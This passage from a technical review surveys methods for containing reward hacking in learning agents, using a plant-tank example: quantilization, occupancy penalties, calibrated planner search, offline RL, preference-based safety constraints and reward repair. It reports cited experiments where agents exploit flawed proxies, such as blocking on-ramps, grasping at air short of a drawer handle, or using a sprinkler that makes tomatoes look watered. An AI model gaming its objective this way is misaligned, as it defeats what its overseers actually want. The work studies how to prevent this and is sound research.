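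The guarantee also depends on what the proxy leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization gives the best guarantee when there is a limit to how much better an action can be than the proxy suggests, but not to how much worse. If the omitted value has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation gives any guarantee.

Carey then tested quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately poor proxy. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary learning agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat ordinary agents on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. In theory, the best result should have come in a pinball game, the only task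 where the guarantee applied. In practice, quantilizers have to learn from a sample of behaviour, and a small $q$ leaves few examples. With $q = 0.01$, the 3,835 hopping demonstrations are reduced to 38.

A box reward gives a quantilizer almost no basis for ranking its options. According to the forum post *When to use quantilization*, an agent with a completely flat proxy should imitate the demonstrations, because departing from them could do harm with no possible gain. An envelope drawn from the log's minimum and maximum values gives every logged shift the same score, so quantilizing makes a difference only when another objective, such as energy use, ranks those shifts.

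### Penalising unfamiliar states

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan) defines a reasonable proxy as one that has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Optimising such a proxy counts as reward hacking only if the resulting policy's true reward is lower than the base policy's.

One test environment is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true objective is a short total commute. The two are correlated in ordinary traffic. But an agent that maximises average speed uses its cars to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars stuck behind the blockade never move.

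Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far a policy has moved from the base policy by comparing their occupancy measures. An occupancy measure $\mu$ gives the share of time, with later time counting for less, that a policy spends in each combination of state and action. The chi-squared divergence is the average, over the new policy's own behaviour, of how overrepresented each combination is:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

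They prove that, with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy reward is normally distributed under the operators' policy. A new policy spends all its time in the best-scoring share of what the operators did, in the same proportions as they did within that share:

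| Share of past behaviour kept | Proxy gain | Allowance for error | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 1.27 | 1.04 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.80 | −0.06 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 5.97 | −4.1 |

The guarantee improves at first and then collapses, although the proxy gain keeps rising. The guarantee describes the worst case; if the true reward followed the proxy equally well at every level, the 1% policy would gain 2.1 standard deviations.

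The agent then maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Developers training language models usually penalise unusual actions instead, but small changes in action can add up to a large change in state. In a simulation of diabetes patients, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time chose nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the patients' glucose typically ended up far outside the healthy range, which a penalty on unusual states would discourage.

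The results below are true rewards, and values closer to zero are better. In the third environment, an agent sets lockdown rules during a simulated pandemic, and the proxy reward omits the political damage they cause.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, unusual actions penalised | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
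| Proxy, unusual states and actions penalised | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

With the state-and-action penalty, the agent achieved more than 80% of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever penalty weight gave the highest true reward. A plant engineer can't measure the true reward and would have to estimate $r$ to set the weight using the formula.

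If every logged state lies inside the envelope, a box reward is constant under the operators' policy. Its correlation with any other quantity is then undefined, so there is no $r$ to estimate and the theorem doesn't apply.

### Searching against a learned reward

An agent can also optimise harder by searching through more plans. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured how this affects simulated robots whose reward comes from preference labels, which are people's judgements of which of two stretches of behaviour is better.

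Their planner starts from a cloned policy, a network trained to copy demonstrations. At each step it makes 256 noisy variations of the cloned policy's plan for the next 20 steps. A learned scorer gives each plan $i$ a predicted return $\hat J_i$, and the planner averages the plans with weights proportional to

$$e^{\hat J_i/\lambda}$$

The planner carries out the first action of the averaged plan and then plans again. A low temperature $\lambda$ concentrates the weight on the top-scoring plans, so the planner optimises harder. Bakshi and Bose call $\lambda = 3$ gentle and $\lambda = 0.01$ hard. Their planner used the true simulator to predict each plan's consequences. They also ran it with a perfect scorer that used the true reward, to separate the scorer's faults from the planner's.

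| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Perfect scorer, hard search | Learned scorer, gentle | Learned scorer, hard | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 | 357 |
| Hopping robot, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 | 539 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 | 840 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 | 852 |
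| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 | 959 |

With human labels, hard search cut the true return on the drawer task by 76% compared with the cloned policy. The robot opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 10 of 10 for the cloned policy, and typically pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. On a window-opening task, however, search helped with every number of labels tried. Using 2,000 synthetic labels made hard search safe on the drawer task but not on the plate task.

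Engineers usually test a scorer on labelled pairs kept out of its training, but this test did not reveal the problem. Accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.97 across the tasks, and the scorer trained on human labels had the highest accuracy and the worst result. This was probably because the person couldn't tell the two options apart in 55 of the 300 pairs. A planner needs these close comparisons most when it chooses among similar plans. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose filled in the true order of every pair, but never when they used only the pairs the person had decided.

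Bakshi and Bose also bound the damage. Let $w_i$ be the factor by which the planner raises or lowers plan $i$ relative to equal weights, and $e_i$ the scorer's error on that plan. The predicted gain exceeds the true gain by the average of $(w_i - 1)(e_i - \bar e)$, where $\bar e$ is the average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|\text{predicted gain} - \text{true gain}| \;\le\; \sigma_e\, s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2}$$

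Here $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors across the $N$ plans, so an error that is the same for every plan does no harm, and $s$ is the distance the planner has moved from treating the plans equally. Spreading the weight evenly over the best $k$ plans gives $s = \sqrt{N/k - 1}$, which is 1 for the best half, 3 for the best tenth and about 16 for the single best of 256. If $\sigma_e$ is 0.5, choosing the single best of 256 plans could overstate the gain by about 8. The worst-case overstatement grows as the planner considers more plans, because $s$ for the single best plan grows with the square root of $N$, while the top score usually grows much more slowly.

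The calibrated rule uses this bound to decide how hard to search:

1. Take 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans and have someone rank each pair. Let $c$ be the share that the scorer ranks the same way.
2. Estimate the correlation between scores and true returns as $\hat\rho = \sin(\pi(c - \tfrac12))$. If it is zero or negative, don't search.
3. Otherwise, estimate the error spread as $\sqrt{1 - \hat\rho^2}$ times the spread of the scores, and set the temperature so that $\lambda s$ equals it. The weights now rise in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially.

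If the scorer agrees on 75 of the 100 pairs, $\hat\rho$ is 0.71 and the estimated error spread is 71% of the spread of the scores. If it agrees on 50, the planner doesn't search at all.

With synthetic labels, the rule kept 94% of the cloned policy's return on the drawer and 86% on the plate, and it succeeded in all 50 runs of each. The rule was much safer than hard search, but the robot would have done better on both tasks by following the cloned policy. The rule beat the cloned policy only on the hopping robot. On the window task, the rule's caution lost some of the gain that search could have brought.

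Most of these calibrations ranked the pairs by their true return, which nobody could do outside a simulator. When the person who had labelled the training data also ranked the calibration pairs, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, because the scorer and that person made the same mistakes. When the other author ranked the pairs, the robot succeeded in all 10. Collecting half of the 500 synthetic labels on the planner's own behaviour helped most. Together with a penalty where several scorers disagreed, this raised the return under hard search from 504 to 975.

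Only two people supplied the human labels, most settings had ten runs, and none of the tasks used a box reward, so the 76% loss does not indicate how much a plant would lose. The inequality still applies to a box reward because it holds for any score. If every candidate plan stays inside the box, a box reward scores them equally, so the planner gains nothing by moving away from equal weights. Once a designer adds energy savings, $\sigma_e$ includes everything people care about that neither the box nor the energy bill measures. The lesson about testing also applies, since an envelope can classify every state in the log correctly and still rank an agent's own plans badly.

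### The price of staying close

All these limits are set relative to the operators' behaviour, so they offer less protection if that behaviour has drifted towards danger. Operators at the Texas City refinery routinely overfilled the tower, and an agent that copied the fastest tenth of their start-ups would probably have done the same. One of the 19 recorded start-ups ended in an explosion, so a limit of ten times the operators' rate would permit an explosion in more than half of start-ups.

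The agent also misses improvements that operators never found. A quantilizer can't choose an action that operators never take, however good it is. In the running-robot task, hard search with a perfect scorer more than doubled the cloned policy's return, and a planner kept close to the cloned policy would miss most of that gain. Whether this matters depends on how good the operators already were.

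The limits are least useful where the operators left no data. If nobody has ever run the tank with contaminated liquid, there are no past actions to sample from in that state. A network trained to imitate the operators will still output an action, but no recorded operator action supports it. The chi-squared penalty is infinite for any state the base policy never visits, even if a fault rather than the agent took the plant there.

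### Learning from plant logs

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent entirely on recorded data, makes a similar trade for a different reason. The agent must estimate the value of actions that nobody tried, and choosing the action with the highest estimate favours actions whose value the agent overestimates. If ten untried actions are all worth 0 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.5. Most methods therefore keep the agent close to the recorded actions.

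In *DeepThermal* (2022), Zhan, Xu and colleagues complained that such methods were too conservative to improve much on mediocre operators. Their system, an early industrial use of offline learning, advised operators at coal-fired power plants in China. They trained it on one to two years of logs per plant, leaving out older data because the equipment had changed and worn. The reward gave 80% of its weight to combustion efficiency and 20% to lower nitrogen oxide emissions, and a separate constraint capped the expected cost of breaking safety limits.

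The agent practised in a simulator learned from the same logs. Zhan and colleagues discarded simulated steps where slightly disturbing the inputs changed the prediction a lot. Among the remaining steps, they left the reward $r$ alone where logged data were plentiful and reduced it where the estimated data density $p$ fell below a threshold $l$:

$$r' = \frac{r}{1 + \kappa \max(0,\; l - p)}$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how fast the reward falls as actions become less familiar. An unfamiliar action can still be worth taking if its predicted reward is high enough. On standard robot benchmarks, tolerating more unfamiliar steps helped when the simulator was accurate and could hurt when it was not.

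Zhan and colleagues report that four plants deployed the system. In tests at one of them, operators followed its advice for 1 to 1.5 hours at each of three power levels, and combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48%, respectively. They estimate that a gain of 0.5% in a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But the tests compared efficiency before and after without a control, so part of the change may have had other causes. They were also too short to show slow harm such as wear.

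Later work makes the trade-off adjustable. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, studied a simulated polymer reactor using logs from automatic controllers with randomly chosen settings. One of their methods, implicit Q-learning, evaluates only actions that appear in the log. It then imitates each of them with a weight of

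$$e^{\beta (Q - V)}$$

where $Q$ is the action's estimated value and $V$ is the estimated value of the state. With $\beta = 0$ the agent copies the log. With $\beta = 1$, an action worth 1 more than $V$ gets 2.7 times the weight of one worth exactly $V$, and with $\beta = 3$ it gets 20 times. The trained agents tended to settle slightly off target, so Durkin and colleagues added a layer that nudges each action towards a lower predicted cost while the reactor runs. They report that the combination can outperform conventional control, though only in simulation.

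These methods guard against errors from thin data, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues guard against a wrong reward. Staying near the logged data helps with both problems, but they call for different limits as the data improve. An accurate simulator is a good reason to let an agent try actions that operators never took, but it doesn't show whether people would want the results. If the reward is wrong, the simulator also makes the agent better at exploiting the mistake.

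## Adding direct human judgement to the envelope

Keeping an agent close to the operators' behaviour limits the damage from a wrong reward, but it can't add preferences missing from the operator log. People can supply some of these by judging behaviour directly. An operator who has never written down why 68 °C is better than 61 °C can still compare two shifts and pick the better one. People can also judge situations that never arose in the plant, if a simulator can produce them.

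### Comparing two stretches of behaviour

Most methods that learn from preference labels use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each trajectory $\tau$ a total cost $C(\tau)$ and assumes that people usually prefer the cheaper one:

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \sigma\big(C(\tau_2) - C(\tau_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

If two trajectories have equal costs, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A cost difference of 1 gives the lower-cost trajectory a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. Training adjusts a neural network's cost for each state and action until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The model works equally well with rewards, with the sign reversed.

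Only differences in cost affect the probabilities, so comparisons can't show how much cost is acceptable. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, therefore also ask whether each trajectory is safe. They treat the answer as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit, whose cost they set to 0. The probability that a person calls $\tau$ safe is then $\sigma(-C(\tau))$. The labels determine both the cost function and the limit, whereas most methods that learn from demonstrations leave the limit for the engineer to choose.

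A cost function can fit both kinds of label and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose five shifts leave the tank out of range for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 88 minutes, an average of 20, and people accept an average of at most 10. Learned costs of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 12 rank every pair correctly and put only the last shift above 10, but they average 4.8, so the agent would treat this performance as acceptable. The labels do little to correct the error, because widening the gap between the last two costs from 6 to the true 82 would raise the predicted probability of the right ranking only from 99.8% to 100%.

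Li and colleagues argue that safety costs often have heavy tails like this because one violation leads to others. A robot that has hit an obstacle, for example, is likely to remain in an unsafe state for a while. They found that the ordinary Bradley–Terry model tends to learn a more symmetric distribution of costs and so underestimates the average cost.

Their remedy is a "dead zone" of width $\delta$ above the limit. For a trajectory that people labelled unsafe, they replace the usual training loss with

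$$-\log \sigma\big(C(\tau) - \delta\big)$$

The network now has to give an unsafe trajectory a cost well above 0. At a learned cost of 1, the ordinary loss pushes the cost up with a strength of 0.27, and a dead zone of 1 raises that strength to 0.5. At a learned cost of 3, the dead zone raises it from 0.05 to 0.12.

Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives every unsafe trajectory a higher learned cost than the ordinary loss would. The proof treats each trajectory separately, although in a real network the costs of different trajectories affect one another. The higher cost may also still be wrong. In the five-shift example, the learned cost of the last shift would have to rise from 12 to 38 before the average reached the limit of 10, and one can't determine the size of that increase from the label "unsafe". While the policy trains, the method adjusts $\delta$ to bring the predicted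 share of unsafe runs closer to the share that people labelled unsafe. This corrects the estimated frequency of violations but not their estimated severity.

The team tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach a target, push a box or press a button without hitting anything. A simulated judge answered 20,000 queries using the true costs, 18,000 of them before the policy began training. The comparison included reinforcement learning from safety feedback, a 2024 method that learns whether each state is safe from labels on longer stretches of behaviour. Each cell gives the return, followed by the true cost:

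| Task | Cap on cost | Agent given the true cost | Dead zone | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Safety feedback (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 20 | 23.5, 20.7 | 23.4, 18.5 | 24.3, 27.0 | 5.8, 8.2 |
| Push a box | 35 | 4.8, 36.2 | 3.2, 34.9 | 4.1, 41.9 | 1.1, 20.1 |
| Press a button | 40 | 9.0, 38.3 | 8.7, 37.5 | 9.0, 50.8 | −2.0, 4.3 |

The ordinary model exceeded the cost cap on all three tasks, while the dead zone kept the cost just below it. The 2024 method was far too cautious. On the target task, it estimated an average cost of about 90 when the true cost was 8. Li and colleagues attribute this overestimate to labelling whole runs instead of short segments.

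On the button task, the ordinary model classified 82% of cases correctly, compared with 80% for the dead-zone model, yet its agent exceeded the cap by more than a quarter. Label accuracy would not have revealed this problem. Bakshi and Bose found a similar gap between a scorer's accuracy and the behaviour it produced.

The result depends on the width of the dead zone. On the target task, widths of 0, 0.1, 1 and 2 gave true costs of 28.1, 27.5, 18.5 and 16.5. The team could see that 1 was the best starting value because it knew the true costs, which a plant engineer wouldn't know. Labels on the agent's own behaviour also mattered. Without the 2,000 queries during training, the cost on the target task was 22.7, above the cap.

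Li and colleagues also repeated the tests with a single cap of 20 for every task. Even for the agent that knew the true cost, returns fell from 4.8 to 1.8 on the box task and from 9.0 to 2.6 on the button task. The dead-zone agent earned about 1.8 on each. Simulated running robots that previously had a cap of 5 used the extra allowance, and one raised its cost from 4.7 to 20.3. The same cap was therefore too strict for some tasks and four times too loose for others. A plant with one cap for start-up and normal running could have both problems. Asking people to label runs from each regime would avoid guessing a cap for each, but someone would still have to collect the labels separately.

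### Asking separately about safety

When people compare two runs, they may weigh speed against danger without saying how. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) separate the two by asking which of two segments does the task better and, independently, whether each segment is safe. An operator could then label a shift with a low energy bill as both the better one and unsafe.

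Their method, PreSa, uses the labels to train a policy directly, without first learning a reward or a cost. It starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that imitates the recorded data, and scores each segment by how much more likely the new policy $\pi$ makes its actions:

$$\psi(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad P(\tau \text{ is safe}) = \sigma\big(\psi(\tau) - z\big)$$

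Here $\beta$ is a chosen weight and $z$ is the average score. Suppose the new policy makes each of a segment's three actions twice as likely as the reference policy did. With $\beta = 1$, no discounting and $z = 0$, the score is $3 \log 2$, or about 2.1, and the predicted probability that the segment is safe is 89%. If people labelled the segment unsafe, training makes those actions less likely.

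Training then fits the task preferences as well as it can while keeping the average probability given to the correct safety labels above a chosen level. This level controls how cautious the agent is. In a simulated drone task, raising it from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the cost from 2.2 to 0.7 times the cap, while the normalised reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54.

Gong and colleagues first tested PreSa with a simulated judge and 10,000 pairs of segments. PreSa exceeded the cap in three of the 17 representative tasks they report. A rival method that learned separate reward and cost models exceeded the cap in 12 but usually earned more reward.

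They then collected labels from people for two simulated driving tasks. To see whether the separate questions helped, they also trained an agent on one overall preference that combined task performance and safety. Human evaluators judged the results without knowing which method had produced them:

| Feedback used | Safe runs, intersection | Safe runs, U-turn | Task performance relative to PreSa |
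|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions (PreSa) | 87% | 83% | 1.00 |
| One overall preference | 80% | 73% | 0.91 |
| Separate reward and cost models | 70% | 55% | 0.87 |

The evaluation used 10 runs per method across three training seeds, so the gap between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Even the best agent was unsafe in about one run in seven, which would be unacceptable in a plant without a separate filter.

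Labelling segments for safety also requires a way to divide up limits that apply to longer periods. In the simulated tests, the team reduced the permitted cost in proportion to a segment's length. If the tank may be out of range for 10 minutes a day, a one-hour segment is allowed 25 seconds. A policy that meets the limit in every hour always meets the daily one, but a single minute out of range makes an hour "unsafe" even if the tank stays in range for the rest of the day.

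### Judgements from many people

Different crews may want different things from the tank and still agree about what is dangerous. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to extract this agreement from ordinary comparisons, with no separate safety question. They assume that each person $z$ judges by a reward with a personal part and a shared part:

$$r(s, a, z) = r_{\text{user}}(s, a, z) + r_{\text{share}}(s, a)$$

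Each person's reward is the sum of a shared part and a personal part. The shared part is $-K$ for any unsafe state-action pair and 0 otherwise. Over a run of $L$ steps, the personal parts of two runs can differ by at most $2L$ times the largest personal reward in absolute value. If $K$ is larger than this, everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one, and a single reward learned from enough of their comparisons will also give every safe run a higher total than any unsafe one.

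This is a strong assumption. If personal rewards range from −1 to 1 a minute, $K$ must exceed 960 for an eight-hour shift. Nobody would then accept even one unsafe minute, whatever the benefit over the whole shift. People might feel that way about a cracked lining, but not about the high flow of an emergency flush.

Learning one reward for everybody also mixes the preferences everyone shares with those of whoever supplied most of the labels. Lin and Brown prove that once one group supplies more than a certain share of the data, its ranking completely determines the learned ranking. With ten possible runs, that share is 90% if people disagree about runs that are adjacent in the group's ranking, and 60% if the two runs they disagree about always have at least five others between them.

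They confirmed part of this with simulated robots. In one task, people who wanted the robot to stand still supplied ten times as much data as people who wanted it to move fast. The learned reward favoured safe runs over unsafe ones, but it also rewarded standing still too much. An engineer who added this learned reward to the reward for a new task would bring in the preference for standing still along with the preference for safety.

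Lin and Brown instead learn a set of skills, each reflecting a way of behaving that some people prefer. A second policy then chooses among the skills to maximise the reward for the new task. Since everyone avoids danger, each skill should too. Lin and Brown report much lower safety costs than for agents trained on the task reward alone, and task performance comparable to that of agents trained with the true safety costs.

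Switching between safe skills could still be dangerous in a plant. If an agent switches from one crew's hot, high-flow settings to another's cool, low-flow ones, the plant could briefly have too much heat and too little flow. Operators can also agree on something unsafe. At Texas City, operators with different goals would probably have agreed that a high level in the tower was fine.

### Repairing an existing reward

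An engineer may prefer to keep an envelope and add only what it misses. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, offer a method that fits this aim closely. They keep the hand-written proxy reward and learn a correction $g$, which depends on the state, the action and the next state:

$$r_{\text{repaired}}(s, a, s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

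The correction starts at zero, and the method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run this policy $k$ times, and run a reference policy, such as an imitation of the operators, another $k$ times.
3. Ask people to compare each of the agent's runs with each of the reference runs, which gives $k^2$ preference labels.
4. Fit $g$ again using all the labels collected so far.

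The loss for fitting $g$ has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \text{error on the labels} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}} \big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}} \big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

The second part discourages any correction when the proxy already ranks a pair as people do. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the third part discourages changing the preferred run's reward, so the method mostly lowers the other run's reward. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as the proxy agrees with more of the labelled pairs, which lets evidence eventually override these assumptions.

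Lowering one reward and raising the other would both fit a label, but they can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the tank agent can hold one of three temperatures, all inside the envelope, and earns 1 for each degree of heating it saves relative to the operators' 68 °C:

| Temperature | Proxy reward | True value | Reward after lowering 61 °C | Reward after raising 68 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
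| 61 °C | 7 | −5 | −1 | 7 |
| 66 °C | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 68 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The agent first chooses 61 °C, but people prefer the operators' 68 °C. If training responds by raising the reward at 68 °C, the agent copies the operators and misses the better option. If training instead lowers the reward at 61 °C, that one comparison is enough to correct the reward, and the agent moves to 66 °C, which saves energy and which people prefer to 68 °C.

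The repair can also stop too soon. Suppose the agent could also hold 64 °C, with a proxy reward of 4 and a true value of 1. After the first correction it would choose 64 °C, which people prefer to 68 °C. The proxy and the label then agree, and the agent may never try 66 °C. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove only that the repaired reward eventually leads to a policy at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes unlimited data and error-free judges who assess the quality of decisions rather than the reward collected.

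This method works well with a plain box reward. If the box gives two temperatures the same reward but people prefer one of them, the method counts this as a disagreement and lowers the reward for the other. The method works less well where the envelope is too strict, as with the emergency flush, because it then has to raise a reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, glucose and pandemic simulations that Laidlaw and colleagues also used. They added a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes and can reach a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered. A simulated judge used the true reward to label the pairs. After two rounds, the repaired reward led to better behaviour than every alternative in three tasks and matched the best alternative in traffic. The two rounds required 722 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 3,042 in the glucose task and 12,482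 in the pandemic task.

Learning a reward from scratch took more labels than repairing an existing one. In the tomato task, after about 1,800 comparisons, the resulting agent still stayed at a single tomato. The labels had always favoured runs with more visits to tomatoes, and the learned reward gave credit for every visit instead of only the first. Other methods could eventually match the repaired reward in some tasks, but their performance often rose and fell as labels arrived, so without the true reward nobody would know when to stop. The reduction in labels therefore depends on the task, and each result averages only three training runs.

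Much of the benefit came from comparing the agent's runs with those of a different policy. When the agent's runs were compared only with one another, the agent kept returning to the sprinkler because the labels never covered the rest of the grid. A reference policy that acted randomly worked almost as well as one that imitated people, since it also visited different states. An engineer couldn't run random actions in a real plant but could run them in a simulator, which the engineer would need anyway to see what the flawed agent does before it reaches the plant.

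The team also tried a proxy that wrongly penalised three of the nine tomatoes. The method needed more labels but still reached nearly the best possible behaviour. This is some evidence that the method can repair an envelope that is too strict, provided the judges see what lies outside it.

### Labels, judges and rare conditions

Tests with simulated judges make these methods look less laborious than they would be in a plant. At 30 seconds per comparison, the 20,000 queries in Li and colleagues' tests would take one person 167 hours, and two rounds of the pandemic task would take 104 hours. Some runs would also be hard to judge in 30 seconds, such as those in the glucose task, where each stretch of behaviour lasted up to 1,920 time steps.

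People also make mistakes. Li and colleagues measured how far the learned distribution of costs was from the true one as they added wrong labels on the target task:

| Wrong labels | Distance with dead zone | Distance with ordinary Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 |

The dead zone helped when errors were rare, but its advantage had disappeared by the time the error rate reached 30%. Disagreement between people causes a different problem, because their labels aren't wrong. If 60% of operators prefer 68 °C and 40% firmly prefer 62 °C, the Bradley–Terry model fits a difference in reward of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4. It would fit the same difference if every operator slightly preferred 68 °C. If the agent chose 62 °C for a small saving, it would override most of the staff in the first case but wouldn't upset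 anyone much in the second.

If engineers draw segments at random from the log, conditions that are rare in the log will also be rare in the labels. Suppose the tank's liquid is contaminated for six hours a year, and an operator compares 300 pairs of short segments. The chance that none of the 600 segments shows contaminated liquid is about 66%. An engineer can avoid this by simulating the contamination and asking the operator about it, instead of waiting for it to appear in the log.

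The judges may still never have seen such a condition. Suppose operators at Three Mile Island had watched simulator recordings of two responses to a high water level and low pressure, one that kept the emergency pumps running and one that cut them back. If both recordings had ended after five minutes, the operators would probably have preferred cutting back the pumps, since they did so in the accident. If the recordings had continued for three hours, the one with the pumps cut back would have shown the core uncovered. Longer recordings let people judge results instead of relying on their predictions, but only if the simulator gets the results right.

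An agent can also exploit a learned reward, as it did in Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, and repairing a proxy doesn't rule this out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents on the repaired rewards for more steps than the repair had used. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the glucose task. They advise training a new agent for about as many steps as the repair used. An engineer who later uses a faster computer to retrain a plant's agent for more steps would therefore need new labels on its behaviour, even if the reward hasn't changed.
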